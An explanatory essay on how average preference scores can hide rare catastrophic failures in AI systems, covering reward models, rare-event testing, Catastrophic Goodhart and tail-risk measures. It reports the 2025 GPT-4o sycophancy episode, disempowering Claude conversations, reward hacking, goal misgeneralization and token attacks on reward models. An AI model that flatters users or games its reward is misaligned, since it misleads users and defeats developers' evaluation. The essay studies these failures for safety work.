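# Average preference scores, tail risk and rare-event testing of aligned AI systems

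## Preference scores, failure rates and the two sources of chance

A preference score measures how much people like an AI system's output. Companies use these scores to train AI assistants (chatbots such as ChatGPT) and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor), and to decide whether a new version is better than the old one. Tail risk is the risk of very bad, very rare outcomes, such as an agent deleting a hospital's records. Because a preference score is an average over mostly ordinary interactions, it can rise while such outcomes become more common.

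Rare-event testing estimates how often a failure happens when it is too rare to show up in a normal test. Engineers developed many of its methods for physical systems such as self-driving cars, and researchers have since adapted them to language models. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, give the usual reason for such testing, which is that a rare but severe failure can matter in practice once enough people use a model.

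### From comparisons to a score

Most preference scores start from comparisons. A rater sees a prompt (the text that a user submits) and two answers, and picks the better one. The rater may be a hired annotator, an expert or another AI model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out that the choice of rater determines which distinctions a model can learn from the data.

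The classical way to turn comparisons into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which *Users as Annotators* (2025) traces to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. Each item has a hidden strength, r, and the difference between two strengths fixes how often one item beats the other:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here exp is the exponential function. Two items of equal strength each win half the time. The stronger item wins 73% of comparisons when the gap in strength is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 95% when it is 3.

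An Elo rating, used in chess and in public chatbot rankings, follows the same Bradley-Terry curve in different units. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. A win rate is the share of comparisons that a system wins against a named opponent, usually with a tie counted as half a win. The Bradley-Terry formula converts between win rates and rating gaps, so a 60% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 0.41 in strength, or 70 Elo points. A thumbs-up rate involves no opponent, because the user sees only one answer. It is the share of rated answers that users liked, and it covers only the users who chose to rate.

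Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. During training, the reward model scores both answers in each recorded comparison. The penalty is −log P, where P is the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula assigns to the rater's choice from those scores. If the preferred answer leads by 1, the penalty is about 0.31, and if it trails by 1, the penalty is about 1.31. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes this as logistic regression (the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome) on differences in reward.

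The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 2 and 1 predict the same choices as scores of 102 and 101. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt changes no predictions either. A reward model's score therefore has no natural zero, and no particular value marks the point at which an answer becomes dangerous. An average reward is mainly useful for comparing two systems on the same prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held back from training, its calibration (whether answers that should win 73% of the time do so) and the behaviour it produces downstream, instead of treating the raw score as an absolute measure of value.

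The formula also rests on assumptions about people. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four:

- Preferences are transitive, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- A single number captures everything that raters care about.
- The probability of a preference depends only on the difference between two such numbers.
- Each comparison is independent of the others, with no effects from individual annotators.

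Real data often violate these assumptions. One rater may want brevity where another wants detail, and a single rater may weigh accuracy against tone differently from one pair of answers to the next. The fitted score is then a compromise between several standards. It predicts well enough what most people will like, but gives little information about why they like it.

### How training uses the scores

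*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes the standard method, in which developers fit a reward model to comparisons and then use it to train the language model by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

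In practice a reward model is one signal among several. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. It starts with a model already trained on a large body of text, trains it further on example answers, and then runs reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, the reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

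OpenAI uses preference scores to help steer training, and again to help decide whether to release a model. Before release, it gives the candidate model to a small number of users in an A/B test (a trial in which different users get different versions) and looks at thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

### What counts as a failure

A failure probability answers a different question from a preference score. It needs a run, a failure event and a distribution.

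A run is one complete use of the system, from the input to the end of the output. For a chatbot, that may be a single reply; for an agent, it may be an afternoon of work with hundreds of steps. A failure event is an outcome defined in advance that either happens in a run or does not, such as "the answer contains usable instructions for making chlorine gas". The grader is the person, program or model that applies this definition. One grader will count a vague or partly wrong recipe as a failure and another will not, so the measured failure rate depends on the grader.

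The deployment distribution is the mix of situations that arise in real use, each with its frequency. The failure probability is the chance that one run, drawn from a stated distribution, ends in the defined failure. Unlike a reward score, it has a true zero and a fixed unit, but its meaning depends on the distribution. A chatbot for children and a tool for chemists could run on the same model with the same definition of failure and have very different failure probabilities.

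*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses this vocabulary to explain how a test before release can miss failures that occur afterwards. The test prompts may come from a different distribution than real queries. Even when the distributions match, users often send orders of magnitude more queries than the testers did, which raises the chance that at least one produces a failure.

### Input chance and output chance

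The outcome of a run depends on chance in two ways. First, nobody knows which input prompt will arrive next. Second, a language model normally samples its output. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment and draws one, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely word or fragment, so apart from small technical variations, all the chance is in the input.

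Let q(x) stand for the probability that the system fails on the input x, over repeated samples of its output. When the failure is a particular behaviour, such as giving the chlorine recipe, q(x) is also called the elicitation probability of that behaviour. The overall failure probability, p, is the average of q(x) over the deployment distribution:

p = sum over all inputs x of (frequency of x) × q(x)

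Researchers often study only one of the two sources of chance, the input or the model's output. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) contrasts earlier methods, which feed random inputs to a deterministic predictor, with its own, which holds one input fixed and estimates how often the model's random output goes wrong. The paper also notes that red teaming, in which testers look for inputs that make a model misbehave, can find such an input without establishing how often the failure occurs.

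Safety tests have tended to neglect the randomness in a model's output. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that they typically sample only one or a few answers per prompt. When the researchers sampled repeatedly at temperature 1, significantly more queries produced at least one harmful answer, including from models that had looked safe. They also found that rewriting a query with no hostile intent could change q(x), the probability of harm, by several orders of magnitude, so two prompts that a person would treat as the same question may carry very different risks.

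### Two systems with the same failure rate

Two imaginary systems both fail once in a million runs. In the scattered system, 1% of prompts are vulnerable, and each vulnerable prompt leads to a failure once in 10,000 tries, so the overall rate is 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million. In the concentrated system, one prompt in a million always leads to a failure and the others never do.

A test that runs each fresh prompt only once cannot distinguish these systems, however many prompts it uses. Their results start to differ when the same prompt is run a second time. The table shows repeated independent runs of one randomly drawn prompt.

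| Tries of the same prompt | Expected failures, either system | Chance of at least one failure, scattered system | Chance of at least one failure, concentrated system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | about 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | about 1 in 160 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The expected number of failures is the same in every row, but the systems differ in how many different prompts those failures involve when each prompt is retried. Suppose each system runs a million prompts, in exactly the proportions above, 100 times each. Both should produce about 100 failures. The scattered system's failures will involve nearly 100 different prompts, almost all of which will fail once and work the other 99 times, while all 100 of the concentrated system's failures will come from one prompt.

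This changes what a developer can do about a reported failure. An engineer who reruns the offending prompt on the concentrated system will reproduce the failure and can work on that prompt. On the scattered system, the rerun will produce an acceptable response 9,999 times out of 10,000, so the engineer may well close the report as a fluke. Repeated tries on the concentrated system won't help a malicious user who hasn't found the one bad prompt, but 10,000 tries of a vulnerable prompt on the scattered system give a 63% chance of at least one failure.

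Real systems presumably lie between these extremes, with q(x) close to zero for most prompts, small for some and large for a few. A single overall rate does not determine how q(x) is distributed across prompts.

### From a rate to a count

Whether a failure probability of one in a million is a lot depends on how many runs there are, because the expected number of failures is the number of runs multiplied by the failure probability.

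ChatGPT illustrates the scale, with 2.6 billion messages a day as of July 2025 (Harvard Gazette, 2025). Khaberni's *ChatGPT يتلقى 3 مليارات رسالة يومياً* (2026), an Arabic-language news report from September 2026, cites the New York Post for a newer figure of about 3 billion. That may be low, because weekly users rose from over 700 million in mid-2025 (UNU, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*) to 1.2 billion (OpenAI, *DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). If people still wrote as often as they did in 2025, the total would now exceed 4 billion messages a day.

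If a system receives 3 billion messages a day and each message counts as one run, a failure with a probability of one in a million happens about 3,000 times a day. At one in 100,000, it happens about 30,000 times a day, and at one in a billion, about 3 times a day, or roughly 1,100 times a year. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) identifies events between these last two rates as too rare for plain sampling (running the system on ordinary inputs and counting failures). It also notes that large-scale use can make such events eventually certain.

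Multiplying the failure rate by the number of runs gives the expected number of failures even when failures come in clusters. The chance of a day without failures, however, depends on whether the runs are independent. At a failure rate of one in a billion, that chance is about 5% if they are independent, but if the failures all come from one prompt that people send in bursts, there may be long periods with no failures and then many in one afternoon.

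### "Aligned" as a claim to test

In this field, an aligned system is one that its developers have trained to behave as they intend. Some developers write down how they intend their models to behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. In its 2025 account of the ChatGPT update, OpenAI acknowledged that stating such goals is not enough and that "they need to be backed by strong evals" (evaluations).

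The word "aligned" describes the aim of the training, and whether the training worked has to be tested. To make the claim testable, a developer has to specify a failure, a grader, a distribution of inputs and an upper limit on the failure rate. The limit matters because safety training can reduce unsafe behaviour without eliminating it, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* notes. Suppose that training lowers the chance of a harmful answer to some prompt from one in two to one in 10,000. The model will now pass almost any test that uses the prompt once, but if 100,000 people a day enter it, about ten of them will still get a harmful answer.

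## Why a higher average score can come with more catastrophic failures

The claim that a system's average preference score can rise while its catastrophic failures become more common rests on three premises:

- On a bounded scale, a rare event can change the average only slightly, however bad the event is.
- A comparison records which answer won, but not how bad the losing answer was.
- Raters sometimes like a harmful answer, or do not notice the harm.

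Rare events affect an average score so little that the score can improve even as catastrophic failures increase. Comparisons also leave out some information, and raters don't notice everything, which can hide failures that are not especially rare.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, states that a system's excellent average performance can conceal rare but severe failures. Navaie argues that when losses have a long tail, the average does not summarise what matters. In a pilot survey of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that only four reported worst-case or adversarial results. This is weak evidence of how common such reporting is, since one person did all the coding and the 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 69%.

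### A rare failure barely moves a bounded average

Suppose that every run gets a score between 0 and 1, and that some event happens with probability p. The overall average is then:

average = (1 − p) × (average without the event) + p × (average when it happens)

The two averages on the right differ by at most 1, so the event shifts the overall average by at most p. On a scale from 0 to 100, the limit is 100 times p. This limit holds however severe the event is, because a rater cannot give less than the lowest score.

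In a hypothetical example, model B wins 55% of its comparisons with model A, a lead of about 35 Elo points. A fails catastrophically once in a million runs, and B once in 10,000. Even if B loses every comparison in which it fails, the extra failures lower its win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, from 55.01% to 55%, or about 0.07 Elo points.

An effect this small is very hard to measure. The standard error of a win rate near one half is about 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of comparisons. Reducing it to 0.00005, half the size of the effect, takes about 100 million comparisons. Even then, the developer couldn't tell what caused the deficit, because slightly worse formatting in one answer out of 10,000 could produce the same result. At ChatGPT's scale of about 3 billion messages a day, model A would fail 3,000 times a day and model B 300,000 times.

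Which model is better depends on how bad a failure is. If each ordinary win counts as one unit, B's net lead is 0.10 units per run, because it wins 55% of comparisons and A wins 45%. B also has about 0.0001 more catastrophic failures per run, which cancel that lead if each one counts as a loss of about 1,000 units. If a catastrophe is worse than that, A is the better model despite its lower win rate. Most people would presumably consider the loss of a hospital's records far worse than a thousand slightly less pleasing answers.

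The same arithmetic affects training, which normally stops short of the best possible score. An agent may have learned a stand-in for its intended goal that leads to the same behaviour in nearly all training situations. If the exceptions are rare enough, pursuing the wrong goal lowers the average reward by less than the shortfall that training tolerates anyway. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that when such exceptions are more common in deployment, training for the highest expected value can permit a nearly optimal policy (a rule for choosing actions) that pursues the wrong goal. The paper also proves that training to minimise the worst-case shortfall rules out such policies, provided that the training comes close enough to its own optimum.

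### A comparison leaves out how bad the loser was

Ordinary comparison data does not give severe failures more weight than their frequency suggests. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) illustrate this in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* with three prompts. One model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. A second model improves spelling and style on the other two prompts, each improvement worth 0.2 units. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the first is far more valuable.

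Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only choices between answers can always find the model the developer would most prefer, however many comparisons it has. This is because different priorities across prompts can produce exactly the same choices. For example, a developer who cares far more about the medical prompt than the other two would record the same wins and losses as one who cares equally about all three.

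The Bradley-Terry model offers a partial solution, because it infers the strength of a preference from how consistently people choose one side. Raters might split 55 to 45 over a matter of style but reject a dangerous answer almost unanimously. A 55% preference gives a reward gap of 0.2 and a 99.9% preference gives a gap of 6.9, so the dangerous answer would count about 34 times as much as the difference in style.

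But that difference reflects how much raters agree, which is a poor guide to how severe a mistake is. As Whitfill and Slocum point out, nearly everyone also prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one. The formula therefore gives the spelling mistake and the dangerous medical advice about equal importance. Real datasets also usually contain only one judgement per pair of answers, which is too few to show how consistent people's choices are.

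Training makes trade-offs between prompts even when the data contain no guidance on how to make them. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples through a run of Direct Preference Optimization. The overall loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples was higher at the end than at the start.

They propose asking annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements from five annotators, who reported that naming an amount took about 6 to 10% longer than choosing the better answer. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on the choices. People can therefore report how strongly they prefer an answer, and comparisons lose most of that information.

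Whitfill and Slocum's method helps less with rare catastrophes. They prove that it finds the best model when the data cover every prompt and every pair of answers, but a failure that no annotator has encountered has no price. The differences between answers in their dataset are also mostly everyday ones. In one example with a high price, 6.34, the worse answer was a spreadsheet error message instead of a list of data structures. In another with a low price, 0.13, both answers were accurate and one was more formal.

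### Raters may approve of the harm

A failure lowers a preference score only if raters dislike it. When they like it, more failures mean a higher score.

In April 2025, for example, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic, so that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or good judgement. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI later concluded that several changes, including the new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, had together weakened the main signal that held sycophancy in check.

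OpenAI's offline evaluations (tests on fixed sets of prompts) looked good before release, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report syndicated in Khaleej Times, cites four employees as saying that OpenAI had narrowed many candidates down to the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. Among these, a version that staff called HH stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

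Accounts differ on how clearly OpenAI was warned before the release. According to OpenAI, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy in hands-on testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises the New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because users had reacted well to the model. It completed the release on Friday, April 25, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began a full rollback on Monday.

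This was a broad shift in the model's behaviour, so expert testers could sense it in ordinary use, and OpenAI recognised the problem within about two days of full release. The episode is good evidence that users can reward behaviour that a developer considers harmful. It provides no direct evidence about failures that occur once in a million runs, because those would not change the model's general tone and testers would not notice them.

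Controlled experiments support the point about approval. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the queries involved deception or illegal acts. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility for conflicts and repair them. The 2025 preprint of the same title reports that validation increased users' trust, which gives developers an incentive to keep their models sycophantic.

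### Approval of rare harms in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring rare failures. It examined 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could give a user false beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements or lead to actions that conflict with the user's values. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from none to severe.

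The most common severe problem was potential for reality distortion, which includes confirming a user's delusions. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 cases. Yet even if users rated every conversation and gave all of these cases a thumbs-down, the overall thumbs-up rate would fall by less than 0.08 percentage points.

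Sharma and colleagues applied the same classification to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline, and this held for beliefs, value judgements and actions.

The pattern partly reversed in conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened. Ratings fell well below the baseline when users had adopted value judgements that were not their own, or had acted against their values on Claude's advice. These users often expressed regret, for instance about sending a message Claude had drafted. However, users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. People can report a harm only if they recognise it, and someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy usually does not recognise that belief as a harm.

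These ratings are only suggestive. People who click a rating button may differ from other users, and they rate whole conversations, so nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. The approval figures also combine moderate and severe cases, and moderate cases are more common. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, estimates that about one in 245 conversations in the main sample had moderate reality distortion potential.

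Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model (another name for a reward model) favours disempowering answers. This preference model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers and sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used best-of-N selection, which generates N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

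As N increased, the rate of disempowering answers did not change substantially. This is less worrying than the users' ratings, because it suggests that the preference model, unlike the users, did not favor such answers. But selecting from more answers raises the preference score by design, and the higher score came with no clear reduction in disempowering answers. The grader was noisy, which may have hidden a small effect. The test also used prompts on which disempowering answers were common, so it does not show how selection affects very rare failures.

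### Optimisation can multiply a rare error

The comparison between A and B treats the two models as fixed, but developers train a model to raise its score, and this training can favor answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a "reward-model generalization gap", in which a reward model may predict preferences well on the answers in its training data but poorly on the answers that the newly trained language model produces. For example, if raters usually preferred longer answers, the language model may learn to write needlessly long ones.

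To limit this, developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, give the formula for the best policy under such a limit:

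new probability of an answer = original probability × exp(reward / λ) / constant

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that judging the trained model is therefore a prediction problem with exponential weights. An error on a high-scoring answer matters far more after training than before.

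Suppose the original model gives a catastrophic answer once in a million runs. The reward model wrongly scores that answer 10 and correctly scores everything else 0, and λ is 1. Since exp(10) is about 22,000, the formula raises the probability of the catastrophic answer from one in a million to about 2.2%. The reward model's average error rises from 0.00001 on the original model's answers to about 0.2 on the new model's answers. The average reward also rises to about 0.2, entirely because of the catastrophic answers.

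This is the theoretical optimum, and real training may not reach it. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that the model samples, so an answer with a probability of one in a million may never come up. The example still shows that a low average error on the training data cannot rule out a large failure rate afterwards.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives a general upper bound on the damage that errors in the reward model can do. The bound depends on the reward model's squared error on its training data and on a coefficient that measures how far the optimised policy has moved away from those data. The coefficient amplifies the error, and it can be large when the policy often gives answers that were rare in the training data. The bound assumes that the policy gives no answers that were impossible under the training distribution. The actual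 damage may be smaller than the bound.

Best-of-N selection amplifies rare errors less. If a catastrophic answer has a probability of one in a million, the chance that it appears among N samples is at most N in a million, so choosing the best of 16 answers can make the failure at most 16 times as common. But the reward model's average accuracy still gives little assurance. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a limit on how far the selected answers can fall short of the best achievable quality, and that limit grows with the reward model's largest error.

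### Catastrophic Goodhart

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked whether a KL penalty can protect against errors in the reward. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. In the paper, the measured reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error.

The result depends on the tail of the reward's distribution, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, the probability of a value above t falls at least as fast as some exponential, while in a heavy-tailed distribution it falls more slowly than any exponential.

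Kwa and colleagues prove that if the original model's reward is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL penalty. Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the original model but very occasionally produces an answer with an enormous reward. In their construction, rewards above a threshold t occur about once in t runs. Each of these runs adds at least t to the total reward, so the average rises by about 1 or more, whatever the threshold.

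The table shows the penalty for doing this for each of two distributions. The original probability of a value above t is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed distribution and exp(−t) in the light-tailed one.

| Threshold t | How often the new policy exceeds it | KL penalty, heavy tail | KL penalty, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | once in 1,000 runs | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | once in a million runs | 0.00003 | 1.00 |

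As the extreme answers become rarer and more extreme, the penalty almost disappears with the heavy tail but stays near 1 with the light tail. If the high rewards come from heavy-tailed error while true value is light-tailed, the policy's true value is no better than the original model's. "Catastrophic" refers to this failure to improve. The theorem describes a system with an excellent average score and very rare, badly misjudged outputs, but it does not show that the policy causes a disaster.

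The same paper has a more encouraging result, but it needs stronger assumptions. If the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty lets true value grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the error and the true value do not seem to be independent in practice.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text and 16,000 sequences from a chat model, and the score distributions were mostly consistent with light tails. They then searched specifically for high-scoring text and found none extreme enough to produce the effect. There are more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so these checks cannot rule out a few with extreme scores.

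Training will not necessarily find these policies, even though they exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty weight would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence, and true quality might then improve too. They consider the bad outcome likely in some other setups, such as those that hold the KL divergence at a fixed target.

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory in 2026. Open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so the researchers created heavy tails by raising a small reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their order. They then trained a language model on these scores and scored its answers with a stronger reward model. Under a KL penalty, the training reward generally kept rising, while the stronger model's score rose at first and then collapsed. A Rényi penalty, which penalizes large increases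 in the probability of particular answers more heavily than a KL penalty does, mostly prevented the collapse.

In a second experiment, they trained a model to attack a reward model with sequences of tokens (words or word fragments) that can be nonsense to a reader. This time heavy tails appeared under the KL penalty without any change to the scores. Both experiments measured average quality, using another reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. The results support the claim that a score can rise without a matching rise in quality, but neither experiment counted catastrophic failures.

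### Better models are often safer too

One objection is that the models people prefer have often also been safer. According to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, advances in alignment have significantly reduced the likelihood of harmful outputs. Anthropic also reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. This pattern makes sense if more capable models make fewer mistakes of every kind and developers improve safety training alongside helpfulness.

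The objection is right about the general trend, which is compatible with the argument. A higher score may be reasonable evidence of fewer failures when a developer has trained two models similarly, but it is weaker evidence when the developer has changed what the training rewards, as OpenAI did before the April 2025 update.

A rare problem can also get worse while a common one improves. In the conversations that Claude users rated, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine the cause. A shift towards riskier topics does not fully explain the increase, because rates also rose within those topics. Different users may have started leaving feedback, or people may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

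### Safety data help with the harms they cover

Developers consider more than users' preferences. OpenAI includes safety in its reward signals and can block a release based on its safety evaluations. Developers can also include many more dangerous prompts in their data than users would send.

The argument is considerably weaker for known harms, because a test can include them more often than they occur in deployment. A failure's frequency in the test limits how far it can move the average. Suppose that 10% of the test prompts ask for help with a weapon, and that model B fails on half of them. Those failures could lower its score by up to 5 percentage points, which the developer would probably notice.

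Safety evaluations protect only against the harms on the developer's list. HH was among the candidates that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations, according to Khaleej Times. OpenAI explains that the safety evaluations that could block a launch focused mostly on direct harms by malicious users, whereas a sycophantic model can harm people who mean no harm. After the episode, the company promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a launch over it even when A/B tests look good.

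Averaging can also hide failures within a safety test. Navaie observes that researchers can test a system with adversarial inputs and still report only its average performance on them. A model that refuses 99.9% of dangerous requests has an excellent safety score, but the 0.1% it fails to refuse may include the request that would do the most harm.

### Scoring catastrophes at their true cost

A mathematical objection is that a good average does limit the probability of very bad outcomes. Markov's inequality states that if a loss is never negative, then for any positive level c:

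probability that the loss is at least c ≤ average loss / c

Markov's inequality is correct but of little use on a scale from 0 to 1. If a system's average score is 0.95, its average loss is 0.05. If a catastrophe gets the lowest score, for a loss of 1, the inequality guarantees only that catastrophes happen in at most 5% of runs, which is 500 times model B's failure rate. To guarantee a rate below one in a million, the average score would have to exceed 0.999999, so almost every rater would have to be completely satisfied with almost every answer. A win rate of 50% against an equal opponent guarantees only that at most half of all runs are catastrophic.

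The bound becomes much tighter if the loss assigned to a catastrophe reflects its true severity. Suppose that ordinary shortcomings still add an average of 0.05 to the loss per run, but a catastrophe adds 1,000,000. Model A, which fails once in a million runs, then has an average loss of 1.05, so Markov's inequality limits its failure probability to 1.05 in a million, very close to the true rate. Model B has an average loss of about 100, and its limit is also very close to its true rate of one in 10,000.

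Developers can only estimate these true averages from tests. If a developer runs model B 1,000 times, there is about a 90% chance that no catastrophe occurs. The test's average loss will then be around 0.05, while the true average is about 100. Putting 0.05 into Markov's inequality gives an upper limit of one in 20 million on the probability of a catastrophe, which is 2,000 times too low. If one catastrophe does occur, the test's average loss jumps to about 1,000, which is ten times too high.

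The usual error bars don't reveal this problem. If ordinary losses have a standard deviation of 0.1, a test without catastrophes gives a standard error of about 0.003, so the estimate looks very precise even though most of the true average loss comes from an event missing from the sample. A developer therefore needs to know the failure probability to know the average loss, and cannot use a small test's average to establish that failures are rare.

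Capping the losses makes the average easier to estimate, but it removes the information that made the bound useful. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that has no incentive to take huge losses into account if its designer squeezes profits and losses into a fixed range. Conditional value at risk is the average loss over a chosen fraction of the worst runs, so ordinary runs don't dilute the bad ones. But an estimate of it still depends on whether the test happened to include those bad runs.

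## Measures that look at the worst outcomes

Because a plain average gives rare failures so little weight, some researchers measure the bad end of the score distribution separately. They mainly use four measures:

- The threshold probability is the chance that a run is worse than a fixed level of severity.
- Value at risk (VaR) is a quantile, the score that marks off a chosen worst fraction of runs.
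- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average score within that worst fraction.
- Worst-of-k sampling draws k answers to each prompt and keeps only the lowest score.

### The four measures on one set of scores

Suppose that a model answers five prompts four times each, and a grader scores every answer from 0 to 100.

| Prompt | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
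| A | 90 | 88 | 92 | 90 |
| B | 85 | 80 | 10 | 85 |
| C | 75 | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| D | 95 | 90 | 95 | 100 |
| E | 40 | 50 | 45 | 45 |

If S is the score of a random run, the formulas are:

threshold probability = P(S < t)

VaR at level α = the smallest score s for which P(S ≤ s) is at least α

CVaR at level α = the average of S over the worst fraction α of runs

worst-of-k = the average over prompts of the lowest of k scores

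Let the threshold t be 20, α be 10% and k be 4. One of the 20 scores is below the threshold, so the probability is 5%. The worst 10% of scores are 10 and 40, so VaR is 40 and CVaR is 25. The lowest scores on the five prompts are 88, 10, 70, 90 and 40, and their average is 59.6. The last column of the next table shows the results if the worst answer scores 0 instead of 10.

| Measure | Value | Value if the worst answer scores 0 |
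|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 74 | 73.5 |
| Threshold probability (below 20) | 5% | 5% |
| VaR at 10% | 40 | 40 |
| CVaR at 10% | 25 | 20 |
| Worst-of-4 | 59.6 | 57.6 |

VaR stays the same because it ignores everything beyond the quantile. For this reason, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* that quantiles often underestimate tail risk, and they prefer CVaR. The threshold probability doesn't change either, but a tester can choose a threshold that matters, whereas the data determine where a quantile falls.

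Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use an equivalent formula for CVaR that is convenient for training:

CVaR at level α = the maximum over η of [η − (1/α) × average of max(η − S, 0)]

With η at 40, only the score of 10 falls short, by 30 points. The average shortfall over all 20 runs is 1.5, and 40 − 1.5/0.1 gives 25 again. A training program can adjust η and the model together, without sorting the runs first.

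Unlike the other three measures, worst-of-k is calculated separately for each prompt. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) uses it to test whether models answer consistently, with 60 clinical cases and 10 answers to each. When a grader only marks answers right or wrong, worst-of-k is the share of prompts on which all k answers are right. In *CARM* (2026), one baseline version of the model Qwen3.5-9B scores 70.42 with one answer per problem and 44.38 with 16. According to the paper, this does not measure robustness to adversarial inputs or to a different mix of prompts, since only the model's own randomness varies.

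### A one-in-a-million failure

CVaR works poorly for very rare failures, although it seems a natural measure of tail risk. Suppose a failure happens once in a million runs and a tester computes CVaR over the worst 5%. The failure makes up 0.000001/0.05 of those runs, or 2 in 100,000. That is 20 times its share of all runs, but on a scale from 0 to 100 it still lowers CVaR by at most 0.002 points.

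Model B from the previous section, which fails once in 10,000 runs, loses at most 0.2 points. A slight improvement in its other weak answers would hide that loss.

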